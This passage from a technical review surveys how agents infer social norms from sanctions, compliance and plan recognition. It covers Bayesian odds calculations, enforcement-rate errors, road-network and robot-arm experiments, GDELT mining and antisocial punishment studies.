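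Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier methods in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. Methods that learn from compliant behaviour fail when agents usually violate the norm, and those that learn from violations fail when agents usually comply. ONI depends on both kinds of behaviour, so either extreme is a problem for it. The simulated restaurant has 25 tippers and 21 non-tippers, which is close to the most favourable case, so the results don't show how well ONI would work in a restaurant where only one customer in 50 leaves without tipping.

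### Which kind of norm to look for first

ONI treats a sanction as punishment for an omission, while PNI treats it as punishment for an act. An observer in a new society doesn't know which is right. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* advises looking for obligations first, which makes sense because PNI can nearly always find an act that could explain the sanction, whereas ONI needs to find an act in the unsanctioned episodes that is missing from the sanctioned ones.

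However, the researchers left this combined procedure to future work, and it could produce false obligations instead. Suppose some park visitors eat and litter, and are sanctioned, while the rest eat, put their wrappers in a bin, and aren't sanctioned. An observer that looks for obligations first would infer that visitors must use the bin after eating. It would then consider the sanctions explained and might never look for a prohibition on littering. Most visitors would either follow both rules or break both, but someone who takes the wrapper home would break only the inferred obligation. To tell the rules apart, the observer would need to see whether anyone sanctions such a visitor.

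### Deadlines and amounts

A person violates an obligation only once the time for fulfilling it has run out. In the restaurant, the customer's departure serves as the deadline, but an auction has no such event. Savarimuthu and colleagues note that one auction house may require payment within an hour and another within a day. ONI records only the order of events, so it would produce the same obligation to pay for both.

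Ignoring time also affects the comparison between episodes. One unsanctioned bidder in the auction record had won an item but not yet paid when the episode ended. This bidder may still have had time to pay, but the algorithm counts the episode as a win without payment, which lowers the score for paying from 100% to 83%.

The researchers suggest adding deadlines in future work. In their example, a market has a norm of payment within 120 minutes. One observer sees winners pay after an average of 100 minutes, and another sees an average of 150, so the two would infer the same obligation with different deadlines. But average payment times are poor evidence of a deadline, because people can pay well before it. The time at which sellers begin to sanction unpaid bills would be more informative, if sellers react promptly.

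Amounts raise a similar difficulty, because the restaurant record shows that a customer tipped but not how much. If the norm is 20% and waiters shout at customers who leave 10%, sanctioned episodes will also contain tips. If every sanctioned customer left something, "pay, tip, depart" will appear in both the sanctioned and unsanctioned episodes, and ONI will find no missing act.

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *Identifying Conditional Norms in Multi-agent Societies*, mention tips of 10% and 20% as an example of a conditional norm, but their method deals with prohibitions. In their park example, littering is forbidden only within a certain distance of a bin. The observer already knows that this distance matters. It measures how far each punished litterer was from the nearest bin and takes the largest distance as the edge of the forbidden zone. It can also ask other agents for their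 figure and adopts that figure if it is larger.

A similar method could be used for tips. If waiters shout at customers who leave 5%, 8% and 12%, the required tip is probably more than 12%. But the observer would first have to know that the size of the tip matters, and to record it as a share of the bill. A single mistake can also distort the estimate, because it depends on the largest sanctioned value. If a waiter misreads the bill and shouts at someone who left 25%, the observer will conclude that the required tip is more than 25%.

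## Inferring norms from the plans agents choose and avoid

If every customer tips, no waiter shouts at anyone for not tipping, so methods that start from sanctions have no evidence to use. An observer can still learn from how people pursue their goals. Suppose a path across a lawn is as good a way to the station as any other, but nobody takes it during a week of observation. A rule against walking on the lawn would explain why.

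Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*. The observer works out which goal each agent is pursuing, lists the other ways of reaching it, and looks for what agents always avoid or always do. A master's thesis that Oren supervised in 2012–13 had already tested a version of this idea.

### Recognising the plan behind the acts

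To know what an agent avoided, the observer must know its alternatives. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the observer and the agents share a plan library, a stock of ready-made ways to reach goals. The library is organised as a hierarchical task network, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Travelling by air, for example, breaks down into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and flying, and a traveller can get to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. Choices like the last one, where several options serve the same goal, can reveal norms.

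Plan recognition works backward from actions to the goal. Oren and Meneguzzi do this by parsing, which computers use to find the grammatical structure of a sentence. A grammar rule that expands a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase has the same form as a recipe that expands "travel" into three subtasks. When someone buys a ticket, cycles to the airport and boards a plane, the observer can group these acts into subtasks and the subtasks into a trip, much as a parser groups words into phrases. The observer may have to wait before grouping the acts, because two plans can begin with the same ones.

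The library covers what is physically possible and what everyone knows about it, such as which road is full of potholes. It leaves out the norms, such as a speed limit that the police enforce on one stretch of motorway.

Each norm in this scheme applies during a particular task, called its context. Oren and Meneguzzi's example is a ban on passing through London while travelling, written **F**<sub>travel(X,Y)</sub> at(london). A traveller who flies from Aberdeen to Paris via London violates it, but someone who stays at home in London does not.

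### The basic algorithm on a small map

On an invented map, visitors walk from a gate to a station. They can go through the market, down a lane or across the lawn, and all three routes lead to a bridge and then to the station. The real norm forbids walking on the lawn.

The observer begins by treating every place as possibly obligatory and none as possibly forbidden. After each trip, it marks every place the visitor passed through as not forbidden, since it assumes that nobody violates norms. If the visitor avoided a place on an alternative route, the observer treats that place as possibly forbidden, unless it has already marked it as not forbidden. It also stops treating a place as possibly obligatory if the visitor did not pass through it.

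| Trip observed | Possibly forbidden | Possibly obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| Through the market | Lane, lawn | Gate, market, bridge, station |
| Down the lane | Lawn | Gate, bridge, station |
| Across the lawn (a violation) | None | Gate, bridge, station |

The observer identifies the right prohibition after two trips, without seeing a single sanction. On the third trip, a careless visitor crosses the lawn, and the observer concludes that walking on it is allowed. It never reconsiders, however many other people walk round. The observer can also lose a true obligation after one violation, because it can remove candidates from its list of possible obligations but never add them.

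The bridge, by contrast, stays on the obligatory list because there is no other way to the station. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that some supposed obligations will be places agents cannot avoid, and they plan to filter these out. In an unpublished trial on a road network, their implementation found the prohibited and obliged states and tasks when all drivers complied, but it also produced many false obligations when it had data from only a few trips.

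If the lane didn't exist and everyone went through the market, the algorithm would propose both a prohibition on the lawn and an obligation to go through the market. Either norm alone would produce the same walks, so watching more compliant visitors make this trip could never show which one holds.

### Allowing for violations

Oren and Meneguzzi's extension replaces the lists with counters. For each possible norm, the observer counts the occasions that support it and those that count against it, and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose 20 visitors cross the map, 12 through the market, seven down the lane and one across the lawn. A prohibition on the lawn then has 19 trips in its favour and one against. For a prohibition on the lane, the counts are 13 and seven, a ratio of about 1.9, and for one on the market they are eight and 12. With a threshold of five, the observer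 would accept only the prohibition on the lawn, but with a threshold of one it would also accept the prohibition on the lane.

This keeps the prohibition as a candidate despite the one careless visitor, but the procedure handles obligations less well. As printed, it never increases the count against an obligation, so every place that anyone has visited remains a candidate, except those the final check removes because they also appear as prohibitions. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the number of potential obligations grows with the amount of data. An obvious fix would be to increase the count against an obligation whenever someone reaches the same goal without fulfilling it.

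The counters also take up a lot of memory, because the observer needs a pair for every possible norm. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states. If each state could be obligatory or forbidden in the context of any of 50 tasks, the observer needs over 100 million pairs. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest compressing the stored counters, which helps as long as agents visit only a small fraction of the possible states.

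### Other reasons for staying away

If only one visitor in 20 crosses the lawn, a norm may forbid crossing and that visitor broke it, or crossing may be allowed but the lawn is muddy and only that visitor had boots. Oren and Meneguzzi admit that differences in cost produce false positives in their method. An observer can also miss a norm that does exist, because agents may break it whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty, and a profitable violation can become so common that it looks permitted.

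The algorithm can also mistake something permitted for something forbidden when a norm blocks the way to it. If every path to a bench crosses a forbidden lawn, compliant agents will never sit there, and the algorithm will report the bench as forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless in practice, because a compliant agent couldn't reach the bench anyway.

The same happens with places that lead *to* the lawn. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied inverse constraint learning, in which a machine infers constraints from demonstrations that all respect them, in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They proved that the best behaviour for an expert who avoids the forbidden states is also best for one who avoids every state from which a violation is inevitable. A learner that sees only safe driving will therefore mark as forbidden both the tree and the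 positions and speeds from which the car can no longer miss it. On the map, a one-way alley that leads only to the lawn would look as forbidden as the lawn.

These errors are harmless until the map changes. If the city opens a side exit from the alley or a second path to the bench, the newcomer will keep avoiding the alley and the bench for no reason. Qadri and colleagues likewise warn against applying a learned constraint to a system that moves differently.

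### Plans against violations on a road network

Lazzarin's 2012–13 thesis, *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, compared the basic algorithm with the early version of the Prohibition Norm Identification method. Three simulated agents drove around a network of 16 junctions in which five randomly chosen one-way road segments were forbidden. Each of the 40 trials ran until the agents had made at least 400 moves. In the plan-based test, the agents never broke a norm, and Lazzarin varied how often the observer could see where they were.

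| Observer sees each driver | Forbidden segments found (of 5) | Forbidden segments cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| After every move | Nearly all | None |
| Every 2 moves | 3.7 on average | About 1 |
| Every 3 moves | 1.4 on average | More than 3 |
| Every 4 moves | Mostly 0 or 1 | Nearly all |

The observer rarely suspected a permitted segment. With full visibility it did so at most twice in a trial, nearly always on the same few roads that no driver found convenient. Lazzarin had changed the observer to compare each trip with a single shortest route instead of every possible route. This may partly explain the low rate, since the observer had no reason to suspect long detours.

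The method collapsed when visibility fell because the observer had to guess what happened between sightings. In Lazzarin's example, a driver goes from junction 9 to junction 11 through junction 10, but the observer sees only the two ends. The driver could also have gone through junction 13, using a forbidden segment. The observer picks one of the two routes at random, and if it picks the wrong one, it permanently concludes that the forbidden segment is allowed. After five such trips, the chance that it still considers the segment possibly forbidden is only about 3%, so more data makes this observer worse.

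In the violation-based test, drivers ignored the norms in half of their plans, and the observer received a signal whenever a driver had used a forbidden segment. The observer looked at the last two moves of every driver and discarded heavily used segments. It found forbidden segments but marked almost 30% of the network as forbidden, and it averaged nearly 11 mistakes per trial. When Lazzarin let it adjust its threshold to keep its list of forbidden segments short, it wrongly marked fewer segments but missed more forbidden ones than it found.

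Lazzarin concluded that plan recognition was the better choice. I would be wary of that conclusion, because the two methods worked under different conditions.

The plan-based observer watched drivers who never broke a norm. The violation-based observer did not know which of the three drivers had set off the signal, so up to six moves could have been the violation each time. Lazzarin also left out norm verification, which could have removed some of the false positives. The experiment does show how much the plan-based method depends on seeing nearly everything.

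### Assuming that everyone follows the same norms

Later work uses probabilities instead of lists and thresholds. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built an observer that assumes everyone follows mostly the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When several agents with different interests all pass up something they would like, a shared norm becomes a better explanation than tastes that happen to match.

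For each candidate norm, the observer plans as though it were in the agent's position and bound by that norm. It assigns higher probabilities to actions that would be more valuable under those conditions. After seeing the agent act, it raises its belief in the norms that made the action likely and lowers its belief in the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visitor would cross the lawn 70% of the time if no norm forbade it and 10% of the time if one did. Each visitor who walks round then triples the odds that the norm exists (90% against 30%), so three such visitors raise an observer's belief in the norm from 5% to 59%. If the next visitor crosses, the odds are divided by seven and the belief falls to 17%, but two more who walk round bring it back up to 65%. A violation is therefore evidence against the norm but does not refute it. Mud is also less of a problem if the observer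 knows how much visitors dislike it, because the observer would then use a much lower figure than 70% and treat walking round as only weak evidence of a norm.

Oldenburg and Tan tested their observer in a simulated world of apple orchards, private territories and a river that agents had to keep clean. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from other people's territory and a rule that cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. The observer, a newcomer to this world, considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while methods that learn habits by trial and error have needed millions.

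It also learned many norms that did not exist. With all five norms in force, recall reached 83% by the end, but precision had fallen to 32%, from 47% a quarter of the way through, so about two in three of the norms it accepted were false. One false norm forbade moving while the river was more than 55% polluted, which nobody ever did because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Others were near-copies of real norms with a different pollution level. The observer accepted these because it judged each rule separately.

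The newcomer was also slow to learn that farmers must pay their cleaners. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Farmers had to chase a cleaner around the map to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the norm did not exist.

Agents that assume they share norms can even create them. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no established norms, the learners interpreted one another's behaviour as compliance with norms and converged on common rules, many of which served no purpose.

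Differences between agents can help separate norms from tastes. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, combined ten routes from a simulated traveller who liked grass with ten from one who liked rocks. Their method sorts the routes by taste and looks for places that, if forbidden, would make everyone's routes more probable. It correctly identified the water that neither traveller could enter, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden because they were out of the way for both.

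### What a sanction adds

A sanction can settle several of these cases. If a visitor crosses the lawn and a bystander shouts, mud is no longer a good explanation, since people don't usually shout at someone for getting muddy shoes. The timing of the shout can also help an observer distinguish norms that look the same when everyone complies. A visitor who steps onto the lawn, turns back and goes through the market has broken a prohibition on the lawn but fulfilled an obligation to use the market, so a shout at that visitor points to the prohibition. If people walk down the alley undisturbed and hear a shout only when they reach the grass, the alley is probably allowed.

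People reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops paper in the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing the violation, but their estimate rose again if an onlooker asked the offender to put it right. An observer that records only the violation will therefore underestimate the evidence for a norm.

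Current language models infer norms mostly from sanctions and make little use of compliant behaviour. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed them as newcomers in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden norms. The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after sanctions on their own violations, less after sanctions on others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief in one case was that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. This belief persisted through 173 unpunished moves by other agents that contradicted it, and changed only after the model itself was penalised. Every violation in this environment brings an immediate public sanction, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to correct the belief.

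Sanctions can help the observer only if some agent takes the avoided route. They cannot show that a bench nobody can reach isn't forbidden, or that agents may move beside a river that never gets dirty. Where violations are rare but do occur, the observer can combine evidence from plans and sanctions, as Cranefield and colleagues do in their Bayesian method.

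## Weighing evidence when enforcement is rare, noisy or mistaken

An observer that learns norms from sanctions must also decide what to believe when the sanctions stop. In one experiment in the simulated restaurant, the waiters didn't punish anyone from iteration 300 to 600. Agents that knew the tipping norm tried to infer it again every 50 iterations and deleted it if they failed. They began to drop the norm at iteration 400, and by iteration 500 none held it. Some had recovered it by iteration 700, and all had by iteration 850.

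Whether the observers were wrong to drop the norm depends on why the waiters stopped complaining. Tippers in this simulation always tip, so they presumably kept tipping. If the waiters no longer expected tips, the observers were right to drop the norm, though slow to notice the change. If the waiters were too busy to complain, the norm still held and no observer recognized it for about 200 iterations.

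*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a similar loss in one of four neighbouring parks, where punishers could move around. The park's only punisher, who objected to littering, left at about iteration 164, and by iteration 200 nobody there held the norm. This was partly because agents that knew the norm also moved away and were replaced by agents that knew no norms. Infrequent enforcement also slowed learning. In a park where some punishers responded to 25% of littering and others to 5% of eating, an observer identified the norm against littering first.

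The observer has to count violations as well as sanctions to tell a missing norm from one that everybody obeys. If 40 people drop litter and nobody reacts, that is evidence against a norm, but a lack of sanctions proves nothing when nobody litters, because there is nothing to punish. The restaurant and park agents ignore this difference when they decide whether to keep a norm.

### Comparing each norm with no norm

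The Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues takes the difference into account. Their observer watches agents travel across a graph, such as the invented map with its routes through the market, down the lane and across the lawn. It knows the possible routes and where each traveller is going. It considers six types of norm:

| Type | Example on the map | When a violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
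| eventually(n) | Visit the market at some point | At the end of the trip |
| never(n) | Keep off the lawn | On reaching the lawn |
| next(c, n) | From the gate, go straight to the lane | On the step after the gate |
| not next(c, n) | From the gate, don't go straight to the lawn | On the step after the gate |
| eventually(c, n) | After the market, cross the bridge at some point | At the end of the trip |
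| never(c, n) | After the market, keep off the lawn | On reaching the lawn |

For each candidate norm, the observer tracks the odds that it holds against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. Odds of three mean that the norm is three times as probable as that hypothesis. After each trip, the observer divides the probability of the trip if the norm held by its probability if there were no norms, and multiplies the odds by the result.

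Cranefield and colleagues use odds because ordinary probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses of which only one could be true. But a society can have several norms at once, and two of them can require the same behaviour.

Part of the evidence comes from the route a traveller takes. In the model, a traveller first decides whether to respect the norm. A traveller who respects it picks at random from the routes that comply with it, and otherwise the traveller picks at random from all the routes. In most of the experiments, the compliance rate is 99%.

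Without norms, a visitor to the invented map takes each of the three routes a third of the time. If a norm forbids the lawn, the probability of going through the market rises to 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.498. A trip through the market multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.5. A trip across the lawn multiplies them by 0.01, because only the 1% of visitors who ignore the norm would go that way. It takes 12 compliant trips to offset one trip across the lawn.

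An observer that expects less obedience loses less confidence in a norm when it sees a violation. With a compliance rate of 70%, a trip through the market multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.35 and a trip across the lawn multiplies them by 0.3, so about four compliant trips offset one violation. The violation rate is 10% rather than 30%, because visitors who ignore the norm still avoid the lawn two times out of three.

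### How much a sanction is worth

The rest of the evidence comes from sanctions. Let *a* be the enforcement rate, the probability that somebody notices a violation multiplied by the probability that they then punish it. Let *f* be the probability that a step draws a non-normative punishment. The observer can't distinguish these punishments from sanctions, so it records both as signals. If the norm holds, a violation draws a signal with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*. Every other step draws one with probability *f*, as does every step in a society without norms.

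Cranefield and colleagues set *f* at 0.01 and both parts of the enforcement rate at 0.99, which makes *a* about 0.98. The table compares this strict society with an invented lax one, in which only 5% of violations lead to a sanction. It includes only the evidence from signals.

| | Strict society (*a* = 0.98) | Lax society (*a* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by | 98 | 5.95 |
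| An unsanctioned violation multiplies them by | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Unsanctioned violations needed to cancel one sanction | 1 to 2 | About 35 |
| Violations needed, on average, to raise the odds a hundredfold | About 1 | About 80 |

An unpunished violation is therefore strong evidence against the norm in the strict society but very weak evidence in the lax one. An unpunished step that doesn't violate the norm leaves the odds unchanged in both.

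A single sanction can support several norms. Suppose a visitor steps from the gate onto the lawn and somebody shouts at once. The shout supports a ban on the lawn, a duty to go from the gate to the market, and a duty to go from the gate to the lane, since the visitor broke all three at the same step. If later visitors go from the gate to the market, and others from the gate to the lane, without being shouted at, this counts against both duties. The shout doesn't support a duty to visit the market at some point, because a visitor would violate that only at the end of the trip.

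The observer also has to combine the sanction with the evidence from the route. In the strict society with 99% compliance, crossing the lawn multiplies the odds that the ban exists by 0.01, and the shout multiplies them by 98. The combined factor is 0.98, so a punished violation hardly changes the odds, because hardly anybody should cross if the ban exists and hardly anybody should shout if it doesn't. The shout mainly stops the crossing from counting against the ban. If the observer expects 30% of visitors to ignore the ban, the same event multiplies the odds by about 29.

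In a lax society, the observer learns much more from where people walk than from who they shout at. On the map with 70% compliance and 5% enforcement, about one visitor in ten crosses the lawn, so the observer would need to watch about 800 trips before sanctions alone raised the odds of a norm a hundredfold. Routes alone would raise them that much in about 31 trips. However, if visitors might be avoiding the lawn only because it is muddy, the rare sanctions seen over 800 trips could be better evidence.

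### Assuming the wrong enforcement rate

These calculations assume that the observer knows the enforcement rate, but a newcomer usually doesn't. Suppose it joins the lax society, assumes a rate of 98%, and sees ten violations, one of them punished. It multiplies the odds that the norm exists once by 98 and nine times by 0.02, which cuts them by a factor of about 20 trillion, even though the norm is real. More observations make this error worse, because most violations in that society go unpunished.

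Assuming too low a rate does much less harm. An observer that assumes a rate of 5% in the strict society needs about three violations, instead of one, to raise the odds a hundredfold. In the lax society, where the true rate is 5%, the evidence from signals still favours the norm on average as long as the observer assumes a rate below about 16%. An observer unsure of the rate should therefore assume a low one.

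A better solution is to consider several enforcement rates at once. Suppose the observer thinks rates of 98% and 5% are equally likely, and again sees one punished violation in ten. It calculates the factor by which the odds that the norm exists would change under each rate, then averages the two. The factor is almost zero at 98% and 3.75 at 5%, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.9. The observer also learns that if the norm exists, people rarely enforce it.

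The more an observer allows for rare enforcement, the less it can learn from violations that go unpunished. If nobody ever enforces a norm, the observer sees no sanctions, just as it would if the norm didn't exist. No number of unpunished violations can rule out such a norm, so the observer has to rely on whether agents comply.

People seem to consider why an onlooker might or might not react. In Tan and Ong's model of the diner who leaves a tray on the table, whether the onlooker objects depends on whether a norm exists and whether the onlooker personally wants the tray returned. Participants thought an objection more likely when the norm existed, whatever the onlooker wanted. They also became less confident that the norm existed when the onlooker saw the violation and said nothing. They had been told that the onlooker was watching, so the silence was more informative than it would be in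 a crowded cafeteria, where nobody may have noticed.

An observer can also record how little it knows. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an algorithm that represents uncertainty about norms with Dempster-Shafer theory, which gives a claim a lower and an upper limit of support instead of one probability. Before seeing any litter, an observer could set the limits for a norm against it at 0 and 1. After many conflicting observations, it might set them at 0.45 and 0.55. A single probability of 50% could describe either state, but an observer in the first should keep watching before it acts.

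### Tests with and without sanctions

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph of 35 places, with seven real norms among almost 2,000 candidates. The observer watched 100 trips, ranked the candidates by their odds and adopted the top-ranked ones, even if they were less likely than the hypothesis that there were no norms.

Precision and recall measured the observer's behaviour. Precision was the share of its own trips that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of all compliant trips that it allowed itself to make. An overcautious observer would have high precision and low recall. When 1% of travellers ignored the norms, precision started at about 60% with sanctions and 55% without. Both measures rose quickly over the first ten trips, then more slowly.

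Sanctions had a larger effect when 30% of travellers ignored the norms, but the paper describes that effect inconsistently. The researchers report in their discussion of this test that sanctions raised precision and lowered recall, but claim in their conclusion that sanctions substantially improve recall. Their 2015 summary of preliminary experiments makes the same claim as the conclusion, which may therefore reflect older results. The discussion seems more reliable because it describes a particular test and gives a plausible reason for the result. An observer that uses sanctions rules out more routes, and non-normative punishments may lead it to rule out some that are allowed.

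These tests don't show how the method copes with rare enforcement. Travellers ignored the norms at different rates across the tests, but punishers always noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. The comparison in which the Bayesian observer far outperformed the mining and plan-recognition methods used the same enforcement rates. A test with *a* at 5%, and an observer that had to estimate that value, would have been much closer to the problem a newcomer faces.

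### Sanctions that come late or from people who saw nothing

The 2016 method also assumes that a sanction comes immediately after the violation or not at all. Suppose a visitor crosses the lawn in the strict society and an onlooker shouts one step later, when the visitor has reached the bridge. The observer records an unpunished violation on the lawn and multiplies the odds of the real norm by 0.02 instead of 98. It also multiplies the odds of a ban on the bridge by 98.

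Cranefield and colleagues recognise the limitation and note that to remove it, the observer would have to consider which past violation each signal might be a response to. This is harder when the punisher didn't see the violation either. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* gives the example of someone with chocolate all over their face, whom others may disapprove of without having seen the transgression. An observer that saw only this encounter would have no record of the offence.

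The observer may miss sanctions too. If it hears only half of the rebukes in a strict society, it should use an enforcement rate of about 49%, because the rate should reflect the chance that a violation leads to a sanction it can observe. The 2016 model doesn't distinguish sanctions the observer missed from sanctions that never happened, and it assumes that the observer sees every step in the part of a trip it watches.

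Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, allowed for late sanctions when they looked for norms between governments. GDELT is a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They took a year of events from June 2018 and linked those that appeared in the same news sources to get 513,906 sequences of dealings between pairs of countries. They considered 1,640 candidate norms, each requiring or forbidding one of 20 kinds of act, such as providing aid or making threats. Some of these norms applied only after an earlier act. They counted disapproval, rejection and the reduction of relations as sanctions.

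Their observer tracks each candidate norm through each sequence. When a country violates the norm, the observer marks the violation as unsanctioned, and it can change that mark if a sanction appears later. This avoids the problem at the bridge, but the observer may mistake a later rebuke for something else as a sanction for the violation. Linking events through shared news sources makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

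Obligations raise a further problem because the model has no deadlines. If a country never does what a norm requires, the observer treats the norm as violated from the moment it applied. So it could count a rebuke the next day as a sanction for breaking a promise that the country still had a year to keep.

Murali and colleagues also estimated each norm's compliance and sanction probabilities from the data, which avoids having to guess the enforcement rate. Their model fitted the events significantly better than one that predicted each event from the events before it. This suggests that norms help to explain how governments treat each other, but there is no agreed list of real norms to check the individual candidates against.

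### Searching among more complicated norms

The methods above need a complete list of candidates, so they can't find a norm that nobody thought to include. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. Each result contains at most one obligation or prohibition, possibly with a permission that makes an exception to it. The grammar gives "no norm" a prior probability of 50% and favours short, general norms over long, specific ones.

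The observer searches this space by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a random search method. It starts from a random norm, replaces part of it with something new, and decides whether to keep the change. It is more likely to keep changes that make the norm more probable given what it has seen, but it sometimes accepts a less probable norm so that it doesn't get stuck. If the search runs long enough, the observer spends time on each norm in proportion to the norm's probability.

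Cranefield and Dhiman tested this on a simulated robot arm that moved five blocks between three zones. The hidden norm required the robot to put a block in zone 2 if it had just put a red block in zone 1, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. They varied the rate at which the robot ignored the norm from 0% to 55% and told the observer the correct rate.

Up to a rate of 20%, the real norm or an equivalent one had the highest probability. From 25% upwards, "no norm" was sometimes the most probable. A higher rate weakens the evidence from each action, and a complicated norm has a much lower prior probability, so more observations might have reversed this result. The norms that the observer visited most often still gave precision between 77% and 98%. However, a robot that ignored the norm would often comply by chance, because the norm matters only after a red block goes to zone 1, so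 these figures are less impressive than they look.

The searches also failed to converge. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten for each trial and measured their disagreement with a statistic that should fall towards 1, but on average it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The time the observer spent on each norm was therefore an unreliable guide to that norm's probability, although the observer could still calculate and compare the probabilities of the norms it had visited.

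The robot experiment contained no sanctions, so it doesn't show whether the method could learn from rare ones. The method also had to identify only one norm with one exception, whereas most societies have many norms. Oldenburg and Tan judged each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable, and suggest that future observers could first assess norms one at a time and then combine the results into sets. Considering norms together would help when several could explain the same sanction. For example, once the observer is confident that a norm about the lawn explains people's shouts, it should give those shouts less weight as evidence for other norms.

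### Mistaken punishment

An observer can also be wrong about *f*, the rate of non-normative punishment. Suppose it assumes that *f* is 1%, as in the 2016 experiments, and that the enforcement rate is 5%. It watches people eat in a park where eating is allowed, but where bad-tempered visitors shout after 5% of all acts. It will take the shouts as evidence of a rarely enforced ban on eating, and after about 114 meals the odds it gives this ban will have risen a hundredfold on average.

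An observer that assumed strict enforcement would avoid this mistake, because the 95% of meals that went unpunished would be strong evidence against a ban. But the same assumption made it reject a real norm in the lax society. Assuming a low enforcement rate makes the observer less likely to reject rarely enforced norms, but also more likely to accept false ones.

The observer can reduce the problem by estimating *f* from how often people shout after all sorts of acts. If they shout after 5% of everything, shouts after 5% of meals aren't evidence of a norm. But even an observer who knows the true rate needs more evidence when *f* is higher. With *a* at 5%, raising the odds of a real norm a hundredfold takes about 245 violations when *f* is also 5%, compared with 80 when *f* is 1%.

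This estimate works only if mistaken punishments are spread fairly evenly. Somebody who hates picnics and shouts only at people who eat will produce the same pattern as a rarely enforced ban on eating. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to notice that all the shouts came from one person. Cranefield and colleagues propose using trust to weigh the evidence, so that the observer discounts signals from an agent that often punishes trustworthy agents and gives more weight to signals from one that punishes untrustworthy agents. The observer would first need to know whom to trust, and if it judged this by who gets punished, the people shouted at for eating would look untrustworthy.

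## Sanctions given for revenge, advantage or power

An observer can correct for visitors who shout at random once it knows how often they shout. Punishers with their own motives are a bigger problem because they target particular people or acts. Their sanctions form a pattern, as sanctions that enforce a real norm do, and an observer that confuses the two becomes more confident in a false norm as it collects more data.

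One such motive is revenge. If litterers shout back at the people who rebuke them, the observer may infer a norm against rebuking litterers. Another is rivalry. Suppose two groups of park regulars dislike each other, and only one plays chess. If the other group shouts at its rivals whenever it can, shouts will follow chess much more often than they follow most acts, so chess will look forbidden.

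People in charge may also punish to protect their own interests. A warden who owns the park café might fine anyone who brings a sandwich. An observer that infers a rule against sandwiches will predict the fines, but it may wrongly conclude that visitors disapprove of bringing them. Finally, people sometimes enforce a norm they privately reject. A visitor who wants to seem considerate may scold someone for playing a radio, even though he likes music himself. Here the norm exists, but the observer will overestimate how many people support it.

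### Punishing people who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) provides the best evidence that people punish good behaviour. It describes an experiment in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose how many to invest in a shared project and kept the rest. The project paid each player 0.4 tokens for every token the group invested. If all four invested everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a player who invested nothing while the other three invested everything earned 44.

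After seeing what the others had contributed, players could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, while those in Muscat and Athens did so the most. In some cities, students punished these people as harshly as people who had contributed less. The punishment of low contributors varied much less between cities.

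Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Antisocial punishment probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because first-round contributions, made before any punishment, were already lower in the cities that later used it most (a correlation of −0.78). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

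Revenge seems to partly explain antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. This effect was highly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven. Players couldn't identify their punishers, but they could guess that high contributors were the most likely to punish low contributors.

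An observer that looked only at sanctions in one of the harshest cities might infer two norms, one against contributing too little and one against contributing too much. The second could be real, since Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may expect everyone to behave alike and punish anyone who deviates, however generous. They also suggest that some antisocial punishers wanted their targets to contribute more. The researchers defined antisocial punishment by comparing contributions rather than by the punisher's aim, so it can include attempts to enforce a norm.

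Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A newcomer to such a country might reasonably start with less trust in sanctions, but a correlation across so few countries is weak evidence about any particular punisher.

### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

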